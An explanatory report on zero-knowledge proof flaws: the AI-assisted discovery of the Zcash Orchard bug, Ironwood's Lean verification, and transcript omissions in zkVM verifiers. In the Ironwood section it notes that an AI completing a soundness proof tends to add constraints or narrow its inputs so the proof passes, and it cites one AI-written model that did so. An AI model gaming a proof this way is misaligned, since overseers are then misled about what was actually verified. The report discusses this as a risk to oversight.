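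Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to find flaws before attackers did. Hornby, a security researcher with long experience of Zcash, used AI tools alongside traditional methods from the start. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, and Hornby found the flaw the next day, after using the model for what Wilcox and colleagues call a "highly targeted review" of the Orchard circuit.

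Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News (2026), in *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug*, relays details from Hornby's account. He had built his own framework of AI agents for auditing Zcash. He set the model to maximum effort and directed it to look for soundness and privacy failures in the halo2 code and the Orchard circuit. At about 6 p.m. on May 29, one agent reported finding a flaw that could allow double-spending.

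AI auditors produce many false positives, so Hornby had to check whether the report was right. With Claude's help, he first wrote a test against a similar circuit and then tested the real one. He also built a complete demonstration on a private test network that applied the same rules as the real currency, where his wallet's balance rose above 10 million ZEC (the unit of Zcash). None of these transactions reached the public network. The demonstration took about six hours to develop, and Hornby said Claude needed little guidance beyond a few hints.

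The model found the missing constraint and did much of the work to show that it mattered. Hornby chose the circuit and the kind of error to look for, built the tools, confirmed the result and reported it. BlockSec concludes that neither the model nor Hornby would have been enough alone, since human experts had missed the flaw for years and AI audits with older models had missed it too.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new model, because Least Authority's audit also used different tools and had a much broader scope than Hornby's. Least Authority suggests that future audits concentrate on the most security-critical components. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026), from another company that sells audits, claims without a source that the model that found the flaw missed it in three out of four broader runs. If that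 is right, an overseer who hears that "the latest model" has reviewed a circuit also needs to know which parts the model was told to examine.

### Closing the hole without revealing it

Hornby reported the flaw just before midnight on May 29 to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers led the response. They first blocked all Orchard transactions temporarily with a soft fork, a change that makes the network's rules stricter. They then reopened Orchard with the corrected circuit through a hard fork called NU6.2, an upgrade that everyone on the network had to install (Zcash Foundation, *Zebra 5.0.0*, 2026). The repair required a hard fork because changing a circuit also changes the verifying key, the data a verifier needs to check that circuit's proofs.

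Published dates for the fix range from June 1 to June 3. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* gives June 1, Wilcox and colleagues write that the response was complete on June 2, and BlockSec dates the corrected circuit to June 3. The times in the developers' notice, converted here to a common basis, resolve the conflict:

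| Event | US Mountain time | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hornby reports the flaw | May 29, 23:53 | May 30, 05:53 |
| ZODL acknowledges the report | May 30, 06:30 | May 30, 12:30 |
| Soft fork blocks Orchard transactions | June 1, about 21:30 | June 2, about 03:30 |
| Hard fork reopens Orchard with the corrected circuit | June 2, 22:05 | June 3, 04:05 |

Exploitation therefore became impossible on June 1 in United States time, although the circuit was still broken. The other two dates both refer to the repair, in different time zones. In its release notes, Zcash (2026) had forecast the soft fork for about 02:00 UTC, which does not change the date in either column.

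Those release notes called the block on Orchard "precautionary" and did not describe the flaw. They also said that the source code for the next release would be published only after the soft fork. The delay made sense because the corrected code would have shown attentive readers where the flaw was, but it meant that the people who run the network's computers had to install an urgent change without being able to judge the reason for it. According to Live Bitcoin News, the developers began coordinating privately with miners and exchanges on the evening of May 31, and a first attempt at the soft fork had problems. Shielded Labs published its account of the flaw on June 4. BlockSec reports that ZEC's price then fell by more than 40%.

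### Whether anyone used the flaw before

The developers have found no evidence that anybody exploited the flaw, but Orchard's design means that exploitation might leave none. A false proof reveals no more about its private inputs than an honest one does. A nullifier from a double-spend looks like any other, and nobody can match it to a note to see whether that note has been spent before. According to the notice, one possible check is to look for unusual patterns in the number of notes that transactions use and create, but this is inconclusive because normal activity varies so much.

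Theft would leave a little more evidence, because the rightful owner would eventually be unable to spend the stolen note. But the owner might not be able to tell whether the thief had used the flaw or stolen the keys.

The turnstile is the only public check on the total, and it has not shown a shortfall. This rules out an attacker who withdrew more than everyone had deposited, but not smaller withdrawals or false coins that are still in the pool. Blockstream argues that the record shouldn't reassure anyone, because a patient attacker's withdrawals could have looked like ordinary ones. Blockstream is a Bitcoin company, so it is not a neutral observer of a rival currency.

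Shielded Labs thinks earlier exploitation is unlikely, for three reasons. The first is that the flaw had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years, so few people could have found it. This is the best of the three because it applies to the whole four years. But it is based only on people who looked and would have reported the flaw. Anyone who looked for it in order to exploit it would have kept quiet, and to outsiders that would look the same as nobody finding it.

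The second reason is that Hornby is exceptionally skilled, had the newest AI tools and was deliberately racing the attackers. Wilcox and colleagues write that only defensive security researchers had these tools, but they do not name the tools, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 a day earlier. In any case, Hornby's speed is relevant mainly to a race that began with the new model, and it is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker might have done in 2023.

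The third reason is that the developers blocked exploitation about three days after Hornby's report, so anyone who learned of the flaw from their response had little time to use it. This reason does not apply to the period before May 29, 2026.

The case for "unlikely" rests mostly on how hard the flaw was for people to find. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but not for a reliable probability. Shielded Labs acknowledges this and advises users not to rely on its assessment or anyone else's.

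It proposed moving all Orchard coins into a new pool and counting them on the way out. Anyone could then verify that no more coins had left Orchard than had entered it. A commenter on the announcement objected that an attacker who moved quickly could get false coins out before honest users moved their real ones. The count would protect the total supply but would not identify the false coins. If some owners had lost their keys and never moved their coins, false coins could leave in their place without causing a visible shortfall.

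### What a clean AI audit is worth

After the circuit was repaired, users still did not know whether it contained other flaws like this one. Shielded Labs asked Anthropic to audit Zcash with Claude Mythos, another of the company's models. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs* (2026) reproduces a June 12 post in which Wilcox announced that the audit "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol". Yellow's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws* adds that Shielded Labs wrote the prompts and promised more details later.

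Hornby could confirm the agent's report by building a test, but when an audit finds no flaw, there is nothing to test, as with a solver's negative result. The overseer then has to ask how likely the audit was to find a flaw if there was one.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Let p be the overseer's estimate, before the audit, of the chance that another serious flaw exists, and let m be the chance that the audit misses such a flaw. Assume also that the audit reports no serious flaw if there is none. After a clean result, the chance that a flaw exists is:

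p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. If the audit misses only one such flaw in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it misses three in four, as QuillAudits claims for broad runs with Opus 4.8, the chance falls only to about 16%, so the overseer has learned little. Four clean runs would lower it to about 7% if their misses were independent, but they may well not be, because runs with the same model and similar prompts can miss the same flaws.

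We can't estimate m for the Mythos audit from Wilcox's announcement, because it doesn't specify which code the model examined, how many runs it made, or how often it finds flaws of this kind when they are present. Mythos may be much better at this than Opus 4.8, in which case the result is good news. An overseer would have more reason to believe this if the auditors had also run Mythos, with the same prompts, on circuits with a constraint deliberately removed. The old Orchard circuit would be a less reliable test once the flaw was public, since a model might repeat the published answer rather than find the flaw in the code.

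zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), a review of the repaired code, also found no flaw affecting the deployed protocol, and it gives more to go on. Two consultants worked for a week, starting on June 8, on named versions of the code. The firm lists the parts they examined and the parts they left out, and warns that a lack of findings in an area does not guarantee that the area is free of flaws. It used an AI scanner too, but put much of its effort into a machine-checked proof about the circuit, an approach that Shielded Labs was also planning to pursue.

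Clean audit results also go out of date, even if nobody changes the code, because newer models may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Least Authority's audit used the latest models available during its work, but a newer one came out the day before the firm delivered its reports. The firm recommends repeating such audits after major protocol upgrades and whenever new models appear. Attackers, who need to find only one flaw, can also search the code again at those times.

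## The Zcash Ironwood proof: replacing inspection with formal verification

After repairing the Orchard circuit, Zcash's developers still could not rule out that someone had counterfeited coins in the Orchard pool, or that the circuit was missing another constraint. They addressed the possible counterfeiting by opening a new pool, Ironwood, and publicly counting the coins that leave Orchard. To check for missing constraints, they turned to a machine-checked proof in Lean, which is meant to show that nobody can counterfeit coins in Ironwood undetected. Three teams spent over a month on the proof, which contains more than 2,700 theorems.

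### A new pool with separate accounts

Ironwood went live on July 28, 2026, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). It reuses the repaired Orchard circuit and the Halo 2 proof system with minor changes. But as the Zcash Protocol Developers (2026) explain, Ironwood has its own public balance, record of notes and list of nullifiers. Nobody can spend an Orchard note in Ironwood without first moving its value out of Orchard, and the amount moved is public. No new value can enter Orchard, so its balance can only fall.

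ZODL's user guide, *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*, says that genuine coins will cross into Ironwood and any counterfeit ones will be stranded. This is overstated, because the turnstile cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from genuine ones and may strand honest users' coins instead. On the day of activation, about 40,000 ZEC had moved and about 3.6 million remained, so most of the coins had yet to be counted.

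### Balance integrity

The turnstile cannot detect counterfeiting inside Ironwood either. Let D be the total value that has entered the pool, W the total that has left, and U the total value of the notes that people can still spend. Everyone can see D and W, but U is hidden. The turnstile enforces

D − W ≥ 0

while balance integrity is the stronger property that

U ≤ D − W

U may be smaller than D − W because some owners lose their keys. In the earlier example of 100 deposited coins and 1,000 false ones, D − W is 100 and U is 1,100. The pool has lost its balance integrity, but the turnstile does not detect this.

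Balance integrity means that an attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible probability of making the network accept transactions that leave U greater than D − W. The circuit has to ensure that every spent note with nonzero value exists, that each note has only one nullifier, and that the amounts in a transaction balance. The Orchard flaw broke the nullifier rule. Balance integrity does not cover privacy or guarantee that honest users can always spend their coins.

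According to CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026), the developers started with this property because they believe undetectable counterfeiting bugs can exist only in the specification. They argue that anyone can find the effects of a software bug later by replaying the chain's history with correct software.

That is true of some bugs, such as one in the code that adds up public balances, but it is true of circuits only if "specification" includes the exact constraints in use. Zcash's written design already required the address equation that the Orchard circuit failed to enforce. The mistake was in the Rust code that built the circuit, so a proof about the written design alone would miss this kind of error. Replaying the chain would not reveal it either, because old proofs fit only the old verifying key and nobody can make new ones without the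 spenders' private inputs.

### From the deployed circuit to the theorem

zkSecurity's July 14 audit report documents an early version of the circuit proof. The firm modeled the entire Orchard Action circuit, which checks the spending and creation of notes, in Clean, its framework for proving circuits correct in Lean. Lean accepted proofs of both soundness and completeness. To conclude from such a proof that nobody can counterfeit coins, an overseer has to rely on several links:

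| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Lean model has the same constraints as the Rust code | An AI-assisted translation, with no mechanical check as of July 14 |
| The modeled constraints meet the circuit's specification | Lean proofs, with one axiom about the size of an elliptic curve |
| The specification matches Zcash's written protocol | Human review of the top-level specification, but not of every lower-level one |
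| An accepted proof means that the constraints hold | Lean proofs about parts of Halo 2, and cryptographic assumptions |
| The protocol as a whole prevents undetectable counterfeiting | Lean proofs about the design, under the stated assumptions |
| The remaining software follows the design | Security reviews and audits |

Public work on the Halo 2 link includes a proposed contribution to the Ironwood code, listed on zkSecurity's news page, that proves the soundness of two Halo 2 mechanisms. One enforces equality between values in different places in the circuit, and the other checks that values appear in a table.

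The translation from Rust is the weakest part of the July version. zkSecurity warns that it could accidentally have verified a different circuit from the one Orchard uses. The more dangerous translation error is a constraint that appears in the model but not in the code, because the soundness proof can then succeed while the real circuit remains broken. If the model instead lacks a constraint that the code has, the soundness proof will probably fail and somebody will investigate. The completeness proof will not necessarily expose an extra constraint in the model, because honest provers may satisfy it anyway. For instance, honest Orchard wallets always used the right base point.

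An AI system trying to finish a soundness proof is more likely to make the second kind of error, because extra constraints and narrower inputs make the proof easier. zkSecurity found a mild example in one of the library's hash circuits, which does not fully constrain its output when the message is empty. The general soundness theorem is therefore false, and the AI-written model avoided the problem by accepting only messages with at least one piece. This restriction did not affect Orchard, which never hashes an empty message, but another developer could mistake the proof for one that covers the whole hash circuit.

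zkSecurity still thought its process would very probably have exposed any soundness gap in the complete circuit. It was already working on a version in which software checks the model against Halo 2's constraints and people review the specifications at every level. Neither ZODL's guide nor The Block's report on the launch mentions whether that version was ready when Ironwood went live. ZODL describes the finished proof as covering the design rather than every line of code. Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe went further, and The Block quotes him as crediting the collaboration with "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". That is justified only if the model matches the deployed circuit and the assumptions hold.

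### What the proof assumes

ZODL's guide refers to the protocol's "stated cryptographic assumptions" without listing them. Ironwood keeps Orchard's main components, so they should include at least these:

- **Discrete logarithms are hard to compute.** Given a point g and a multiple [k]g on one of Zcash's curves, nobody can feasibly find k. An attacker who could do so might forge notes that were never created. A large quantum computer could break this assumption, and Ironwood's notes therefore contain extra safeguards that would help users recover them in a future protocol.
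- **Hash collisions are hard to find.** A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Zcash uses hashes to record which notes exist, so a collision could let one note pass for another.
- **The challenges behave like random numbers.** Halo 2 uses the Fiat-Shamir method, and a prover who could steer the hash might get a false claim accepted.

The axiom in zkSecurity's July proof concerns the number of points on the Pallas curve, which people have checked by computer outside Lean. Further computation could turn the axiom into a theorem, whereas nobody knows how to prove that discrete logarithms are hard.

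### How much of the work AI did

AI contributed to both the model and the proofs. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports that Project Tachyon, one of the groups developing Zcash, credited AI-assisted proof generation with cutting years of work to weeks. CoinMarketCap describes language models working under human guidance and names participants from the Zcash team, zkSecurity and ZODL. None of these accounts gives the share of the proof that AI wrote.

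Who wrote the theorem statements matters more to an overseer than who wrote the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks only the proofs. zkSecurity's staff reviewed and helped write the top-level specification of the Action circuit. Other specifications in the July version had no human author or reviewer. Many of the theorems are only steps toward a final result. A poorly chosen intermediate statement cannot make a correctly stated final theorem false, but it can mislead a developer who reuses that part of the circuit elsewhere.

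The final statement therefore needs the closest review. The proof has also had some outside scrutiny, since zkSecurity's news page lists an audit write-up on Ironwood's formal verification, with the comment that "the usual 'proved' still needs checking".

### The proof that came before the flaw

A different Lean verification of Orchard had appeared in early May 2026, weeks before Hornby found the missing constraint. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six sets of Lean proofs, which cover the elliptic curves, two hash functions, the signature scheme, the protocol's main equations and parts of Halo 2. Lean's kernel accepted every theorem, and none of the proofs contained a gap. The post lists its axioms and explains why each was necessary. It does not mention whether AI helped write the proofs.

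One of those axioms assumes that Halo 2 correctly enforces the equalities a circuit specifies between values in different places. Replacing it with a proof would not have exposed the Orchard flaw, because Halo 2's mechanism worked but the circuit never specified a necessary equality.

The theorem about multiplying points on the curve is more revealing. It shows that a bit-by-bit computation gives the same result as ordinary multiplication. A computation takes the base point g as a single input and uses that same g at every step. In the deployed circuit, nothing tied the middle stage's base point, c, to g. Ignoring the other stages, the difference for multiplication by 13 is:

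- The May model computes 13g from g.
- The flawed circuit requires the result to be 13c, without requiring c = g.

The theorem about the computation is true, and it remains true whether or not the deployed circuit contains the missing constraint.

The protocol proofs did not fill the gap. One theorem, which the post presents as formal proof of double-spend prevention, states that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same nullifier key, they have the same note commitment (the value that records a note on the chain). This prevents different notes from sharing a nullifier. The Orchard flaw instead let a prover give one note several nullifiers by using keys that did not belong to the note. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes the key is fixed.

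The post does not describe extracting constraints from the Rust code, and the May model differs from that code in at least one detail. It hashes the transcript with Poseidon, while the code in zkSecurity's report uses BLAKE2b. The proofs therefore most likely missed the flaw because they concerned a correct calculation and an idealized protocol, not the constraints in use. The post nevertheless claims, for one of the hash functions, that "the full chain from circuit to cryptographic definition is closed", and an overseer could easily take "circuit" to mean the deployed one.

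### Extracting the constraints from production code

A tool for closing this gap already existed. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) announced Halva, which extracts constraints from Halo 2 circuits into Lean. A later forum post, *Grant Application*, requested $201,600 over 18 months to use Halva on Orchard's deployed circuits and noted that nobody had yet done so. A faithful extraction would have left the same equality out of the Lean model, making it impossible to prove that the circuit multiplies the right point.

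Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, explains how the company Axiom applied this approach to its zkVM, OpenVM. Keccak and SHA-2 are widely used families of hash functions. The work had three stages:

1. **Extraction.** A program reads the constraints from the production Rust code and writes them as definitions in Lean.
2. **Specification.** Axiom wrote a separate Lean description of each hash function from the standards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and audited it against them.
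3. **Proof.** An AI agent wrote proofs that any values satisfying the extracted constraints give the hash that the specification requires. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and comparator checked that the agent had not changed the statements.

A person or an AI agent who writes the model by hand, based on their understanding of what the circuit should do, may include a constraint without noticing that the code lacks it. Extracting the model from the code prevents this easy mistake.

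Sun says that people still have to review the extraction and the specification. If the extraction program adds a constraint or misreads one, the proof is about the wrong circuit. Sun's specification was easier to review than Ironwood's because a hash function has a published standard that does not depend on the circuit. Specifying balance integrity for Ironwood also requires deciding what counts as a note, a spend and an accepted transaction.

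Axiom's theorem establishes that the hash is correct whenever the constraints are satisfied, but not the converse. It would therefore hold even for a circuit whose constraints contradicted each other, because no values would satisfy them. Like most proofs about zkVMs, it gives soundness but not completeness.

Extracted constraints can be hard for people and AI agents to work with. The Lean package *sp1 clean native* therefore keeps two versions of the constraints of SP1, another zkVM. Its proofs use the more convenient version, and a separate "faithfulness layer" proves that this version contains exactly the constraints that SP1 produces. The overseer still has to trust the extraction program, but no longer has to compare the two versions by eye. zkSecurity's planned mechanical check for Orchard has the same purpose.

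### Proving a protocol's rules

Even perfect extraction of a circuit does not show that the surrounding protocol is safe. StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) presents a proof of the logic of STRK20, a protocol that lets users hold and transfer encrypted balances on a blockchain. StarkWare modeled the protocol in Lean as a state machine, which consists of the possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, such as registering an account or creating a note.

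A standard way to prove that a property always holds in a state machine is to show that it holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it. It then holds after any sequence of permitted actions. StarkWare's 230-plus theorems cover every state that valid actions can reach, and establish that nobody can forge a note or spend one twice and that every unspent note remains spendable. This last guarantee goes beyond balance integrity, which a pool could satisfy even if all its users' money were frozen.

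The theorems also cover a "compliance key" whose holder can retrieve all notes and trace coins, a feature some users may not want. A proof shows that a system has the properties its designers chose, but users still have to decide whether they want those properties.

The proof does not cover the contract, the program on the blockchain that carries out these rules. StarkWare leaves that to a separate audit by OpenZeppelin. StarkWare has proved parts of the compiler and of its provers' encoding correct, but those results do not connect the state machine to the contract's code. A similar model of Orchard could have included the rule that every note has one nullifier. A proof that nobody can double-spend would then have been correct for the model even if the deployed circuit broke that rule.

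### What a reader still has to read

Lean's kernel checks every step of the Ironwood proof, so readers don't have to. The remaining risk in those steps is an error in the kernel itself. Readers still need to read the final theorem and every definition it uses carefully. If the definition of an accepted transaction left out some transactions that the real network accepts, an attacker could use one of those without contradicting the theorem.

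The exact wording of the assumptions matters too. A hash function that turns long messages into short outputs must have collisions, even if nobody can find one. Assuming that collisions are hard to find is reasonable, but an axiom stating that none exist would be false, and Lean can prove anything from a false axiom. The reader needs to see the Lean statement of the axiom, since a label such as "collision resistance" could refer to either assumption.

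The reader also has to establish which code the theorem is about. zkSecurity's July report names the versions of the Orchard and Halo 2 code it examined, and Ironwood then introduced minor changes. An overseer needs evidence that the constraints in the model are the ones used to generate the network's current verifying key, and must check again after each change to the circuit.

Developers can make the reading easier. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to write the theorem statements and main definitions for a cryptographic protocol, as well as the proofs. People supervised the work, and one rule was that Claude could not change a definition or statement without explicit instructions. Succinct then published a page that shows the paper's definitions and theorems next to their Lean versions. Readers can compare the two without reading the proofs,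 but they need to know both Lean and the cryptography to notice a difference.

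## Seven verifiers that accepted false claims: six zkVMs and stwo-cairo

The Ironwood proof assumes that Halo 2's challenges behave like random numbers. This assumption helps only if the verifier hashes everything the challenges are supposed to depend on. Between September 2025 and June 2026, security researchers and an AI auditor reported seven verifiers that left something out of the hash. Each could accept a false claim from a dishonest prover, even if the circuit had no missing constraints.

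### How hashing replaces a live verifier

In an interactive proof, the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover's next answer has to fit both. Suppose the prover claims that a hidden formula g(x) is the same as f(x) = 2x + 3, but has committed to g(x) = 3x + 1. The verifier picks a random x and compares f(x) with g(x). Modulo 7, the formulas agree only at x = 2, so six of the seven possible challenges reveal that the claim is false. In stwo-cairo, the proof system behind the blockchain Starknet, a challenge has about 2^124 possible values, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of the Stwo-Cairo Verifier* (2025), so a dishonest prover is very unlikely to pass by chance.

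The prover must commit before learning the challenge. Otherwise, it could choose a wrong formula that agrees with f at that one point. In a live exchange, the verifier ensures this order by sending the challenge only after receiving the commitment.

A blockchain has no live verifier to send random challenges, so the Fiat-Shamir method derives each one from a hash of the transcript so far. The prover adds its next answer to the transcript, and the verifier later rebuilds the transcript from the finished proof and derives the same challenges. If the prover changes a message, the hash and all later challenges change unpredictably.

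A dishonest prover can still try many messages in private and keep the one with the most convenient challenge. According to *VRMaaS* (2026), a paper on verifiable reward models for language models, trying Q transcripts with a κ-bit hash raises the chance of getting a false claim accepted by at most Q/2^κ, assuming that the hash behaves like a random function. With κ = 256, 2^100 attempts add at most 2^−156.

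The limit applies only if the transcript is complete, because a hash cannot fix the order of values it does not include. Designers must therefore put every value that affects a check into the transcript before the challenge that governs that check. This includes the public inputs and outputs as well as the prover's messages.

Violations of the rule were already known. The 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues calls them "Frozen Heart" and explains that an incomplete transcript lets a dishonest prover carry out the protocol's steps in the wrong order. *VRMaaS* credits an earlier description of such attacks to Bernhard and colleagues.

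Values also have to enter the transcript in an unambiguous form. zkSecurity found that a hash function in stwo-cairo padded short lists with zeros, so the lists [1] and [1, 0] had the same hash. The auditors found no way to exploit this, and StarkWare, which develops stwo-cairo, fixed that case soon after. Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, had a more serious flaw of this kind. A prover could construct different transcripts that produced identical challenges, according to *CVE-2026-46654* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Plonky3's developers have patched the flaw.

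### Six systems with the same omission

*Unfaithful Claims*, published in March 2026 by the security firm OtterSec, reports that six systems broke the transcript rule. OtterSec calls all of them zkVMs, although it describes Expander and Binius64 as proof systems rather than virtual machines.

| System | What was missing from the transcript | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals from which later checks start | September 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
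| Nexus | The sum that each component reports for a consistency check | October 2025 | October 24, 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output and the final registers | October 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
| Ceno | Values that summarize memory reads, memory writes and lookups | November 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |

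OtterSec's timeline has a question mark next to the Expander date. OtterSec's post is dated March 3 but lists a Ceno fix from two days later, so the firm must have updated it later. Four of the teams responded within a week, and Ceno's took about four months. Each fix needed one or two lines of code.

In Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64, the missing values were part of the public claim, so a dishonest prover could change that claim after seeing the challenges. In Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, the missing values were intermediate results that the prover supplies to connect one part of the proof to another.

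Nexus shows how such an intermediate result works, and stwo-cairo later had a very similar flaw. Both systems split the virtual machine into components, each with its own table of values. The verifier has to make sure that the tables agree, so that an instruction reads the number that is actually in memory. Whenever a component uses a value a, it adds 1/(z − a) to its sum, where z is a random challenge. The component that supplies the value subtracts the same fraction. (Modulo a prime, dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse.)

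Suppose a program reads the values 3, 3 and 5, and the memory table supplies the same values:

- The instructions' sum is 2/(z − 3) + 1/(z − 5).
- The memory's sum is −2/(z − 3) − 1/(z − 5).

The total is 0 for every z. If an instruction uses 4 where memory holds 5, the total is 1/(z − 4) − 1/(z − 5), which is never 0.

This check is fast because the verifier only adds one sum per component. But the prover supplies those sums, so the verifier must also confirm that each one matches its table, using a later challenge. The transcript rule requires the sums to enter the transcript before that challenge. In Nexus they never entered it, so a dishonest prover could make the total come out as 0 for an invalid run.

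OtterSec showed that false proofs could pass verification for mathematically impossible claims, such as knowledge of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. On a blockchain, the false claim might be that somebody is owed a million dollars. OtterSec does not report that anybody exploited the flaws, and it does not mention AI in connection with the code or the search for flaws. It considers thorough manual analysis necessary for finding such errors.

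### Why the mistake keeps recurring

OtterSec traces part of the problem to research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and prove that version secure. In that version, the verifier's live messages guarantee the right order. A programmer who replaces those messages with a hash has to work out what to include in it, often without fully understanding the protocol.

zkSecurity found a wider gap of this kind when it compared stwo-cairo with a draft of its whitepaper. The paper proved soundness for a single set of lookups, while the code combined several sets into one total. The auditors thought this was safe because the code used separate challenges for each set, but the paper's proof did not cover it. One of the paper's lemmas was also false, although the error did not affect the code. Carmon, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *S-two Whitepaper*, have since published a detailed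 security analysis of the protocol.

The modular design of zkVMs adds to the risk, because the developers of two layers may each assume that the other layer adds a value to the transcript. One remedy, used in Halo 2, is to merge the proof with the transcript so that everything the verifier reads from the proof is hashed automatically. Binius64 has a similar design, but its verifier received the public inputs and outputs separately from the proof, so they were not hashed automatically.

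Developers are also under pressure to make proofs fast, and every hash takes time. Some values can safely stay out of the transcript. For example, the 2025 version of stwo-cairo left out the program, with a comment that the program was the bootloader and did not need to be included. OtterSec accepts that such omissions can be safe but recommends that experts check each one repeatedly. A safe omission may become unsafe if someone later changes code elsewhere.

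As with missing constraints, ordinary tests miss the error because they run an honest prover. If the prover and the verifier both leave out the same value, they still derive the same challenges, and the proof passes. Random changes to a proof are also unlikely to expose the error, since a false value must satisfy the verifier's equations exactly.

The circuit tools described earlier examine constraints, so they miss these flaws too. Kolozyan and colleagues point out that such tools do not test whether a zkVM's cryptographic code follows its specification. For example, *ZKsync Airbender Security*, Veridise's assessment of another zkVM, reports that the firm's tool Picus showed that 21 of 26 circuits had only one possible output for each input, and found a critical missing constraint. People reviewing the verifier found two more critical flaws, which allowed proofs to pass under inconsistent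 challenges. Airbender's developers fixed all three flaws.

zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a different flaw, which Jolt's developers have also fixed. One part of the proof ended with a value, and the next part was supposed to start from that value. The verifier checked both parts but did not check that the second started from the value the first ended with. In a test, the guest program returned its input unchanged, yet the verifier accepted a proof that the input 1333337 had produced 1333338.

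In October 2026, the developers of SP1 fixed a verifier that did not check whether the dimensions stated in a proof matched the data in it. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that a malicious prover might have used the mismatch to get an invalid computation accepted. The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when users sent certain types of proof directly to the Rust verifier. zkSecurity had warned StarkWare about a related danger in 2025 and recommended that a verifier validate any data from the prover that affects which steps the verifier runs.

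### An audit and a proof before the flaw

Stwo-cairo contains a prover and two verifiers for Cairo, the virtual machine that Starknet uses. One verifier is written in Rust. The other is a Cairo program, which makes it possible to prove that a proof was valid and so combine many proofs into one. In early July 2026, Starknet held about $400 million in user assets.

zkSecurity began a three-week audit of the Cairo verifier on July 14, 2025. That verifier did not compile at the time, so the auditors ran their tests on the Rust version. They reported two flaws of high severity, one of which broke the transcript rule: the hash omitted some of the numbers that identify entries in public memory.

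The other flaw was that the verifier did not check that an optional component absent from the proof also had no sum, so it could add an unconstrained sum to the total. One group of memory components was safe from this because the verifier rejected the proof if the number of components in the group differed from the number of sums.

The auditors also noticed that a separate check worked only by coincidence. They warned that refactoring, which means reorganizing code without intending to change its behavior, could remove this protection with catastrophic results. They recommended making the check explicit.

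StarkWare was meanwhile using Lean to verify parts of its proof systems. People wrote these proofs, with advice from Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, and the consultant Yoav Seginer. The work had already uncovered small bugs in other StarkWare code. In March 2026, StarkWare promised "a level of certainty that standard audits simply cannot match", but said its work on S-two, the prover stwo-cairo is based on, was unfinished.

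The results for S-two appeared on June 4, 2026. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, list four things that have to be true before anyone can trust a proof about a Cairo program:

- If the program finishes successfully, the intended claim is true.
- The compiled program does the same thing as the original.
- Any values that satisfy the constraints correspond to a correct run of the compiled program.
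- A proof that the verifier accepts shows that the constraints are satisfied.

The new theorem establishes the third of these for S-two. The team proved that the lookup method is sound if every table satisfies its constraints, the lookup equations hold, and the random challenge falls outside a small set of bad values. The team did not model the code that collects the lookups from all the components, and the theorem does not cover the cryptographic proof itself.

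Avigad and colleagues translated the code that generates S-two's constraints into Lean and proved that the translated version produces correct constraints. They could not work from the finished constraints, as Axiom later did when it extracted them from production code to verify OpenVM's hash circuits, because S-two's list was too large and had too little structure to reason about. If StarkWare changes the production code, the proof still passes until somebody updates the translation.

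### The refactor and the AI auditor

In June 2026, a refactor of stwo-cairo changed how the verifier stores the components' sums and removed the length comparison that had protected the memory components. The sum for one of these components no longer entered the transcript, and nothing else tied it to the component's table. A dishonest prover could therefore choose that sum to make the total 0. The flaw affected both verifiers.

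The Lean theorem that satisfied constraints imply a correct run was still true, but the flawed verifier could accept a proof whose tables did not agree.

*Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) explains how Axiom discovered the flaw. Axiom had built an AI auditor for its own zkVM, OpenVM, and tried it on stwo-cairo. Several AI agents searched for possible flaws, discarded likely false positives and tried to confirm the rest by demonstrating them. The agents could consult a database of earlier findings, including reports that turned out to be wrong.

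Hornby had pointed his agents at the Orchard circuit, but Axiom told its auditor to investigate stwo-cairo without naming a component. The auditor found the unbound sum and modified a prover to exploit it. Both verifiers, left unchanged, then accepted a proof of an incorrect multiplication result, which made the finding easy to confirm.

Axiom reported the flaw to StarkWare on June 5, one day after the date on the Lean paper. The refactor was also done in June, so the flaw was at most a few days old. StarkWare soon deployed a fix on Starknet's main network and paid Axiom a bounty. Sun does not say whether a person or an AI system wrote the refactor.

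Sun concludes that no user assets were at risk, because Starknet accepts proofs only from an authorized prover. An attacker would have had to control or compromise that prover, which made exploitation much harder. But users still had to trust whoever ran the prover to be honest and keep it secure, and a sound proof system is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.
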